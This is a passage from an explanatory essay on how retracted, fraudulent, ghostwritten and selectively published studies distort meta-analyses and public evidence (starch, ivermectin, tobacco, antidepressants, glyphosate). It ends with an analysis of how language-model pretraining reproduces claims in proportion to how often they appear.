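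The checks raise doubts about trials that nobody has retracted. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues, 2026) cites work that applied the checks to 95 trials in Cochrane reviews. The assessors had some concerns about 24 trials and serious concerns about six, and only two of those 30 had a retraction or an expression of concern. An honest but serious error can raise the same doubts as fraud, so the 30 trials are not necessarily all fabricated.

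### Hydroxyethyl starch

Doctors have used intravenous fluids containing hydroxyethyl starch to restore blood volume in critically ill patients. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthesiologist, published many trials of these fluids. He has 221 retracted articles, the most of any researcher in the data Lyu and colleagues used, and 119 of them report randomised trials.

*Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 38 trials that compared starch with other fluids. With Boldt's seven trials included, patients given starch were 1.07 times as likely to die as the other patients (95% interval 1.00 to 1.14). Without those seven trials, the ratio was 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17), or about one extra death for every 66 patients given starch. In the remaining trials, patients given starch also had more kidney failure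 (ratio 1.27) and more often received dialysis or similar treatment (ratio 1.32).

Excluding Boldt's seven trials barely changed the estimate for deaths, because they had only 590 of the 10,880 patients and weighting by precision gave them little influence. But it raised the lower end of the interval from 1.00 to 1.02, which made the result statistically significant, and the reviewers changed their conclusion from no reduction in deaths to an increase. A reader who looked at the estimates instead of the significance threshold would have been worried about starch with or without those trials.

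Zarychanski and colleagues excluded the seven trials because journals had retracted Boldt's later research. They did not show that these trials were false. They judged the trials by their source, and INSPECT-SR now has a check for this. CRD's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*, an appraisal from the University of York, called their conclusion reliable. It also noted that a recent Cochrane review had reached a different conclusion after comparing starch with fewer kinds of fluid and including fewer retracted studies.

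Removing Boldt's work left some questions about starch unsettled. *Hydroxyethyl starch versus other fluids for non-septic patients* pooled 14 articles on intensive-care patients without sepsis and found a mortality ratio of 1.03 (0.90 to 1.17). Egger's test showed no sign of missing studies, but it cannot detect outcomes that a published trial left out. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* describes a trial of 174 patients with sepsis whose outcomes were published selectively, while the US Food and Drug Administration received a more complete dataset.

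### Ivermectin

Ivermectin is a cheap drug against parasites that many doctors hoped would treat COVID-19. Early reviews found large reductions in deaths. Many of them included an Egyptian trial, one of the largest then available, in which ivermectin cut deaths by more than 90%, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*. The preprint server Research Square withdrew the trial's report on 14 July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data. Cruciani's team did not know this when it submitted its review a month later.

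Andrew Hill, a researcher at the University of Liverpool, had included the trial in a meta-analysis. When the news broke, he offered to retract the paper and write an analysis of what had gone wrong, according to a blog post (NEJM, 2022). The new paper, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), separates the trials by quality. The potentially fraudulent trial had a risk ratio for death of 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35), while the trials at low risk of bias had a combined ratio of 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66).

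Weighting these two results by precision gives a pooled ratio of about 0.70 (0.42 to 1.17). Removing the suspect trial shrinks the apparent reduction in deaths from 30% to 4%, even though that trial has only about 13% of the weight. Boldt's trials had little influence because they were small and their results were not very different from the rest. The Egyptian trial's result was extreme enough to matter despite its wide interval.

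Quality checks left little evidence to pool on whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022), in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, found four trials. They rated one as potentially fraudulent and two as at high risk of bias, and had some concerns about the fourth.

Supporters of ivermectin disputed that the withdrawn trial mattered. One team that had reviewed the drug favourably repeated its analysis without the trial and wrote that its results were largely unaffected. But *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that the team had also added data from three new studies and dropped another one without saying so. Repeating an analysis without a suspect trial shows that trial's effect only if nothing else changes.

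Cochrane screened for trustworthiness when it updated its ivermectin review, and excluded seven of the 14 trials in the previous version. The recent meta-analysis that rated eight trials as high-risk found no significant effect on deaths, with ratios of 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) for hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) for outpatients. These intervals allow for a modest benefit, but not for a reduction near 90%.

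### Retracted trials in other reviews

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often retracted trials change the results of meta-analyses. Of 1,330 retracted randomised trials, 312 had entered published meta-analyses. Recalculating 3,902 of these meta-analyses without the retracted trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4%, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and its size by more than half in 15.7%. These figures cover only meta-analyses with at least one retracted trial, where typically one trial in six was retracted, and would be much lower for meta-analyses in general.

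One of their examples closely resembles the 43 papers. A 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery included 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, which together showed 36% more nausea with droperidol. Journals later retracted 16 of the 19. The remaining three gave a ratio of 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), no clear difference. Journals also retracted all eight trials in the review that compared dizziness on droperidol and placebo. A 2014 guideline that drew on the review called the safety of such drugs well established, citing "the huge amount of clinical data available".

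Lyu and colleagues found that six authors had written or co-written 290 of the 1,330 retracted trials, or 22%. Their trials typically stayed in the literature for 14 years before retraction, compared with 16 months for the rest. This concentration arises partly because one retraction prompts people to examine an author's other work. Even so, investigating a single source can expose dozens of bad trials at once. Correcting reviews afterward is less dependable. Of the 847 reviews that Xu and colleagues identified, 324 appeared after at least one of their included trials had been retracted, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of affected reviews are corrected.

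### Paper mills

Only 172 of those 1,330 trials came from paper mills, according to the Retraction Watch database. Mills' customers often don't care what a paper concludes, which is why many mill papers never enter a meta-analysis of treatments.

Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, matched the references of 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences against 10,409 retracted mill papers. They found 299 reviews, or 0.15%, that used at least one of these papers as evidence. The yearly number rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, and 32% of the citations came after the retraction. The rate is a minimum because the match could find only identified and retracted mill papers. Tang and Cai did not check whether the papers had changed any review's conclusions.

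Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, tried to identify unretracted mill papers by their wording. Mills often reuse templates, so the team trained BERT, a language model for classifying text, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and 2,202 papers presumed genuine. The model scores each sentence and flags a paper based on the average score. In the first test, it caught 87% of mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. On a separate set compiled by image experts, it again caught 87% and wrongly flagged 1%.

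The team then screened 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and the model flagged 9.87% of them. The share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% in 2022, so a journal's standing offers limited protection.

The model flagged 9.87% of papers as resembling mill papers, but the share that came from mills has to be estimated. If *p* is that share, the model should flag 0.87*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all papers, where *f* is the share of non-mill papers it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives about 7% if *f* is 4% and about 10% if *f* is 1%. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of the flagged papers are false alarms. By the same calculation, 60% would be false alarms if only 3% of papers came from mills.

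These error rates may not hold for ordinary papers. The presumed genuine papers came largely from four leading journals and from countries with few or no known mill retractions, so they may have been unusually easy to tell apart from mill papers. The low share of flags among papers from the early 2000s suggests that false alarms were rare then, but scientific writing has changed since.

Scancar and colleagues also address the worry that the model may only be detecting Chinese authors' English. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. They are somewhat reassured that 90% of the mill papers it missed had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all test papers. But half of the test papers were presumed genuine, and few of those came from China, so around 90% of the mill papers in the tests must have had Chinese first authors. A 90% share of the misses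 is therefore about what one would expect whether or not the model is biased.

Broader estimates are even less certain. Scancar and colleagues cite estimates that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from paper mills, and that there were more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over 20 years, an average of 20,000 a year. The editorial *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* (Bernard, 2026) refers to estimates of hundreds of thousands of fake papers every year. Production has grown, but the editorial doesn't give enough evidence for a jump of that size. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the researcher John Carlisle's estimate that 26% of the trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* were problematic, but this covers only one journal and includes papers it may have rejected.

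### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and some authors publish them without checking. These references can mislead readers who take citations as a sign of support, as the reference lists in the bixonimania preprints could have done. They cannot distort a meta-analysis, because they have no data to pool.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 references to nonexistent papers in 2,810 articles, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Their system had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of its detections would be wrong. In one 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented and attributed to real urologists. In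 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also reports.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of invented references without classifying individual ones. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess. They extended the trend up to August 2025 to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

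Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice the 4,046 that Topaz's team found there in just over three years. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team started from references with an identifier, such as a PubMed number, which many invented references may lack, and then applied several filters to avoid false alarms, so their count is best read as a minimum. The larger figure depends on the assumption that only language models raised the failure rate.

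Both audits found that most affected papers contain only a few invented references among real ones, so rejecting a few obviously bad papers would not remove the invented references. Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints from bioRxiv that had unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review.

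## Coordinated research in tobacco and medicine

A literature can mislead even when every study in it took place and every reference leads to a real paper. Suppose, as before, that 20% of honest trials of a useless blood-pressure supplement come out positive. A manufacturer that ran 200 small trials would get about 40 positive results. If it published those and withheld the other 160, it would have 40 agreeing papers without fabricating any data.

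Besides withholding results, a sponsor can fund researchers whose opinions or techniques already favour its product. It can choose a question or comparison likely to give a good result, for example by testing the supplement against no treatment instead of a placebo, so that patients' expectations count as part of the effect. It can write a paper in-house and find academics to sign it, which is called ghostwriting. Ghostwriting may not change any result, but it hides the paper's origin, which a reader needs to know to judge how much the paper adds. Without funding any research, a sponsor can also publicise only the favourable part of other people's, which changes what people see of the literature but not the literature itself.

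### Tobacco

In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article on the growing evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. The next year, doctors in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed to fight the evidence with research of their own, as Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner recount in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), drawing on the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. It officially existed to support research on smoking and health, but it mainly found, funded and promoted work that contradicted the link between smoking and disease, a link the companies' own researchers had already found.

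In its first year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. The industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was sound, and a reviewer checking it for risk of bias would have had no reason to mark it down. The companies valued it because a second cause of lung cancer helped them obscure the role of cigarettes.

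Passive smoking became a problem for the tobacco industry in 1981, when the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of non-smokers' wives. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, describe the industry's attempts to refute him by producing "a credible alternative study".

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, searched two medical databases and a database of symposium proceedings and found 106 reviews of passive smoking and health from 1980 to 1995. Of these, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 29 of the 39. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that those 29 made up 94% of all the reviews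 by affiliated authors, which implies a total of 31. Of the 75 reviews by unaffiliated authors, only ten (13%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful.

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 among affiliated authors and 10 to 65 among the rest, an odds ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, the odds ratio was still 88.4 (95% interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews did not conclude "not harmful". Of these factors, only affiliation was associated with the conclusion, so sorting the reviews by quality would not have separated the two groups.

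These numbers also limit how much the affiliated reviews could count as evidence. *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (Law 1993) reports that expert committees in several countries had found passive smoking to be a definite hazard. Affiliated authors denied this real hazard in 94% of their reviews (29 of 31), and they could have denied it in at most 100% if passive smoking had been harmless. Each denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 31/29, or 1.07, in favour of harmlessness. Even if all 29 denials were independent, their combined ratio would be at most about 7, while a single denial by an unaffiliated author could have a ratio of up to 7.5.

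The association does not show whether the companies changed authors' minds or picked authors who already agreed with them. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* documents an industry-funded review whose conclusions did change. The paper rejects the defence that academics keep final approval of what they publish, because the industry still works to get favourable messages into print.

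### Antidepressants

Drug companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in the application. They specify the main outcome and the analysis in advance and then report the results, whatever they are. The FDA's files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with the published literature for 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

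| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The 11 papers that conflicted with the FDA's judgement highlighted a more favourable result than the planned main one. Nine of them left out the main result, and two gave it less prominence.

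Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, meaning the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.41 in the journals, 0.31 in the full FDA data, and 0.37 in the FDA data for the published trials alone. So roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from trials missing from the journals and 0.04 from how authors reported the published ones. Every drug still did better than placebo in the full FDA data.

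Trials were published selectively, but the comparison can't show whether companies didn't submit the negative ones or journals rejected them. Turner and colleagues also ignored articles that combined several trials, so some of the 23 "unpublished" trials had probably appeared in that form.

Hiding a trial has since become harder, because journals began requiring registration in 2005 and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). The share of negative trials published as negative had risen from about a tenth to 47%, and the inflation in effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The improvement was uneven. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, journals had published two trials, both positive, while the FDA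 also had five negative ones. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of those five.

### The Roundup review

In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, who concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, "does not pose a health risk to humans". In 2017 a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin's lymphoma made internal Monsanto emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee discussed saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it. The outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

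Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors, retracted the review in November 2025. *Better late than never* (Nestle, 2025) quotes his main reasons. The review based its conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and left out other long-term studies. Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write the text without credit as authors, and the company may have paid the named authors without disclosure in the article. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. It has also maintained that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" (Undark, 2026).

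The company's involvement went beyond one article. In 2018, three other glyphosate papers with Williams as an author received long corrections because they had not fully disclosed ties to Monsanto. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) describes a current inquiry into two more. *Suborning science for profit*, which draws on the lawsuit documents, describes efforts to influence editors and get unwelcome papers retracted.

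The retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. Van den Berg objected to hidden authorship and selective use of the evidence, but did not find that anyone had made up data. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans in 2015, while the European Food Safety Authority and several other regulators consider it safe. The European agency had already said that ghostwriting in the reviews would not change its conclusions, because its experts had relied mainly on the original studies and their raw data. Its agreement with the review is separate evidence only to the extent that those studies were not the ones Monsanto had supplied. The US Environmental Protection Agency told The New Lede that its new assessment would not rely on the retracted article (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup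 safety study*, 2025). In July 2026, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, a large group of toxicologists, published an editorial calling on the journal to reverse the retraction.

Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, the historian of the tobacco campaign, traced the review's influence before the retraction. They found that it had 614 citations in one index and ranked in the top 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. In their Undark summary of the study, *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), they write that the vast majority of papers citing the review did not mention its questionable origin. Public health agencies also kept citing it without a warning after 2017. In the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Kaurov says that a 2024 New Zealand guideline used it to support a statement about low acute toxicity.

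On 1 December 2024, three articles in the English Wikipedia cited the review. Several editors had tried to remove it or add a note about the ghostwriting, but others generally undid these changes. Those who undid them argued that Wikipedia's rules for medical sources required any criticism to come from a published review, and that lawyers could have picked the emails selectively. In *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?*, e_mln_e and Bayer (2025) partly defend this position. They note that the same rules keep unfounded health scares out of the encyclopedia, and ask why a warning about the review should appear without the European agency's statement that it made no difference.

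Kaurov and Oreskes also point out that developers train many AI models on Wikipedia and that AI conversations draw heavily on it and on academic papers. They did not test any chatbots, so the review's effect on AI answers is a reasonable guess.

### Selection without corruption

Money can change a field's conclusions without changing any researcher's mind. In 2017 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner called this *industrial selection*. As Weatherall and colleagues explain it, scientists who study the same question often use different methods, and some methods tend to give results that a company likes. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods. Those scientists can then publish more, run larger studies and train more students, who go on to use the same methods.

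Suppose 5 of 20 laboratories use the favourable method. In each generation, funding allows each laboratory using that method to train two successors, while each of the others trains one. After three generations, 40 of the 55 laboratories (73%) use the favourable method, even though no laboratory switched methods.

Holman and Bruner's historical example is a class of heart drugs. Researchers who measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats found they worked very well. Later studies that counted deaths found the drugs substantially increased the risk of dying. Industry had funded studies of heart rhythm but not studies of deaths. The researchers measured heart rhythm correctly, but it was a poor guide to survival.

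Weatherall and colleagues modelled an even cheaper method, in which a propagandist pays for no research. A group of scientists must choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better. They know only that the new treatment's success rate is either slightly above 50% or the same distance below it. In each round, every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it on a few patients and shares the result with colleagues, and they all update their confidence by Bayes' rule. Policymakers, who do no research, start out sceptical, hear from some of the scientists, and update by the same rule. The propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which the new treatment failed more often than it worked.

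Suppose the new treatment's success rate is 60%, and the only other possibility under consideration was 40%. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Five scientists, A to E, treat five patients each per round and share all their results with one another. An official starts out 25% confident that the new treatment is better and hears directly only from A.

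| Round | Successes out of five (A, B, C, D, E) | Results the propagandist passes on | Scientists' confidence | Official's confidence | Official's confidence with no propagandist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 3, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 2 and 2 | 92% | 18% | 33% |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 2 and 2 | 98.9% | 13% | 43% |
| 3 | 3, 4, 4, 3, 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 6% | 53% |

In round 1, A has three successes and two failures, which multiplies the official's odds by 1.5. D and E each have one more failure than success, so each divides the odds by 1.5. The odds fall from 1:3 to 1:4.5, a probability of 18%. By the end of round 3, the treatment has worked in 45 of 75 patients, exactly 60%, but the official has seen 40 of those patients and only 18 successes.

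All the results are genuine, and the official has done the arithmetic correctly, but has wrongly treated what the propagandist sends as a fair sample. If the official knew that there were five scientists and that the propagandist forwarded every unfavourable result, the official could infer that the unseen studies were favourable. A five-patient study comes out favourable with probability 0.68 if the new treatment is better and 0.32 if it is worse, a likelihood ratio of about 2.15. Accounting for the seven unseen studies over three rounds raises the official's confidence in the new treatment from 6% to 93%.

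The official could also listen to more scientists. With five-patient studies, each scientist averages one more success than failure per round. The studies the propagandist selects cancel about 0.51 of a success for every scientist in the field, so the official must follow more than 51% of them to move towards the truth on average. With 20-patient studies, following 11% would be enough, because large studies seldom give misleading results.

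The simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, with up to 50 scientists, show the same tendencies. Under many of the conditions they tried, the scientists settled on the right answer while the policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one. Small studies and small effects made this worse. Adding scientists often did too if each policymaker still followed the same number of them, because the propagandist then had more results to choose from that pointed the wrong way by chance.

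In another version of the model, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the unfavourable ones. The best tactic is to make each study as small as possible. With 1,000 patients and a treatment that works 60% of the time, a single large study would almost certainly favour the treatment, and the propagandist would have nothing to publish. A thousand studies of one patient each would yield about 400 failures to publish. Weatherall and colleagues consider sharing other people's results more effective in many cases, since it costs less and carries less risk of exposure.

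The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model never become suspicious, which makes the propagandist's job easier. The researchers also left out the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong treatment. The model shows that the propagandist's strategy can work on people who reason carefully, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the delay in tobacco regulation the strategy caused. Weatherall and colleagues rely on the historical record for that.

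### How the campaigns came to light

Lawsuits in the 1990s made the tobacco record public. Readers would have learned little from the published articles alone, since three quarters of the 106 reviews of passive smoking did not disclose their funding. A well-informed reader could sometimes supply the missing information, as Law did when reviewing a 1992 book that denied the hazard. Law complained that the book did not disclose its author's consultancy to the tobacco industry.

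For the antidepressants, the evidence came from the FDA. Turner and colleagues found the agency's reviews of four drugs on its website and got paper copies of its reviews of eight older drugs from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act. In this case the published papers did contain a warning, though not every test would detect it. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* reports no visible asymmetry in the ordinary funnel plots for any of the 12 drugs. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, used a funnel plot that also marks where results become statistically significant, and saw severe asymmetry.

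Another test is to compare the number of positive results with the number expected. If the published effect size of 0.41 were correct, a trial with 153 patients, the median for the published trials, would have about a 72% chance of a significant result. About 37 of the 51 trials should then have been positive, but the journals reported 48. Trinquart, Ioannidis and colleagues (2014), in *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*, did this more carefully, using each trial's own size and result. They found an excess of significant results in the published trials (p = 0.05, with a threshold of 0.10) but not in the FDA's full set (p = 0.24). This signal was weaker than the rough calculation suggests. It also depended on the method, since the FDA's set showed an excess too when they took the largest trial of each drug as the best estimate of its effect.

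They also chose these trials because other researchers had already proved the bias. Someone who read only the journals would have had reason to suspect it, but could not have known which trials were missing or what they had found. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* notes that a funnel plot can suggest that studies are missing but can't prove that they existed. A complete registry would at least have shown how many trials there were, which the official in the model didn't know.

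The Roundup emails became public through litigation, but the information took eight years to reach the journal. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him directly until Kaurov and Oreskes wrote in July 2025. No statistical test on the review could have shown who wrote it. But the review openly acknowledged Monsanto for providing data, so a careful reader in 2000 could already have treated its conclusions about cancer as Monsanto's evidence, regardless of who wrote it.

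## What training does with the more frequent claim

A careful reader could have discounted the Roundup review because its acknowledgements named Monsanto. Pretraining has no separate step for discounting a paper. A language model learns to predict what papers contain, so how often a claim appears directly affects the model's later answers.

### Why the best prediction matches the frequencies

Suppose that the 43 papers on the blood-pressure supplement are identical up to a certain point. Forty then continue with "lowers blood pressure" and three with "has no effect". A model gives the false claim, that the supplement works, a probability of *p*, and gives the true one 1 − *p*. The average of the negative-logarithm penalties described earlier is called the *cross-entropy*, and their total over all 43 papers is

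*L*(*p*) = −40 log *p* − 3 log(1 − *p*).

Raising *p* slightly lowers the penalty on the 40 papers and raises it on the other three. The two effects balance when the derivative is zero:

−40/*p* + 3/(1 − *p*) = 0, so 40(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, and *p* = 40/43.

The best prediction therefore gives the false claim a probability of 93%. With more than two possible continuations, the same calculation gives each one a probability equal to its share of the occurrences.

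Earlier, counting the 40 papers as a single dataset gave a probability of about 6% that the supplement works. A model that gave the claim 6% would have an average penalty of 2.62 per paper (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.25 for a model that gave it 93%. Training would push the first model towards the second, because the penalty depends on how well a model predicts what is written in the papers, and 40 of the 43 report that the supplement works.

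How a chatbot chooses its words can make the imbalance worse. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, 93% of its answers will contain the false claim. If it always picks the most likely continuation, all of its answers will. Many systems fall in between, using a setting called the temperature to make likely words even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 40:3 to about 178:1, so 99.4% of answers contain the false claim.

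This calculation counts passages, so a paper that many websites repeat counts many times unless developers remove the copies or give some documents more weight. Repetition can also raise the true claim's share. If guidelines and textbooks repeat the result of the three sound trials in 400 passages, the false claim's share falls to 40/443, or 9%.

Real papers differ in the text before the claim, and the differences may reveal where a paper comes from. Suppose each weak paper mentions the manufacturer's laboratory and each sound trial mentions a university hospital. A model can then learn to predict "lowers blood pressure" after the laboratory's name and "has no effect" after a hospital's. These predictions fit the papers better than a flat 93% for every paper, so training favours them if the model can tell the two kinds of paper apart.

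A user's question usually mentions neither the laboratory nor a hospital. The probability of the false claim is then the probability *w* that the model continues in the style of the manufacturer's papers. If *w* matches the manufacturer's share of the papers, it is again 93%. But if developers have fine-tuned the model on careful medical answers that read more like the hospital trials, *w* might be only 20%, even though the model's predictions for each source have not changed. This works only if something in the text distinguishes the sources, and ghostwriting and undisclosed funding remove that information.

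### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

Honest mistakes tend to differ from one another, while coordinated papers repeat the same claim. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether this difference matters when true and false answers are equally frequent. The experiments trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

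In one version, the errors were random. One solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11, while the solution to the next problem contained an unrelated slip. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the time in both versions.

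Researchers usually measure a preference for truth by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This exaggerates the preference when there are many possible errors. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, about the average here, and the model cannot predict which one will appear. If it matches frequencies, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable.

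Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers the error generator could produce and calculated the correct answer's share of the total. In the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, that share was 59.0% with random errors. Compared with only the wrong answer that had appeared in training, the correct answer's share was 77.6%. The correct answer also had a higher average probability per token than that wrong answer in 87.4% of pairs. Its real advantage over chance was thus 9 percentage points, not the 28 and 37 obtained with the two common measures. On a second set of problems, built differently, the correct answer's share of the total was 59.4%.

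Results for the smaller models are harder to interpret. Their shares for the correct answer were 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%, all below 50%, but small models also give probability to answers they have never seen. On a related set of problems with no false solutions, the smallest model gave the correct answer a share of only 64.1%, while the 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7%. On the second set of problems, the advantage appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

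The correct answer had no advantage over the consistent false rules at any model size. Its share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, its share was 46.7% to 49.3%. Results were similar for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct answer's share was 49.3% to 50.7% against consistent rules and 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors.

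One exception was a consistent rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer had 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

An earlier version of the paper attributed the preference for truth to compression, arguing that true answers follow from a shorter description than false ones. The main evidence was that the correct answer won 47% of pairs with one false rule and 79% with two, chosen at random for each problem. Once Krestnikov added up all the wrong answers, the correct answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and the new version withdraws the claim.

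Predictability fits the results better. When a single visible digit determined which wrong answer appeared, so that the larger models could learn the pattern, the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. Even then, those models gave it more probability than the wrong answer the digit indicated. The saved results can't rule out that the share fell because those models had learned the arithmetic less well.

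Krestnikov also made the wrong solutions more common than the right ones. For random errors, the 86-million-parameter models gave these results:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct answer's share if the model matched frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The correct answer became less likely as errors increased, but it remained more likely than its frequency alone would predict. With four different wrong solutions to each problem, it can still be the most likely single answer at 36%, because the other 64% is split among the wrong answers.

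A consistent false rule doesn't have this weakness. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 53% of pairs when the two were equally common. That share rose to 72% when 60% of the solutions were false, 85% at 70% and 90% at 80%. These percentages count pairs and don't measure how much probability the false answer received. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favour the more common answer in every pair, so the smallest model followed the majority somewhat less closely than the formula predicts.

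The 40 weak papers are more like a consistent invented arithmetic rule than like random errors, because they all give the same wrong answer. The question of whether a supplement works also has only one wrong answer, so errors can't vary much. Forty honest but careless studies of the size of the effect would be closer to random errors, with some estimates too high and others too low.

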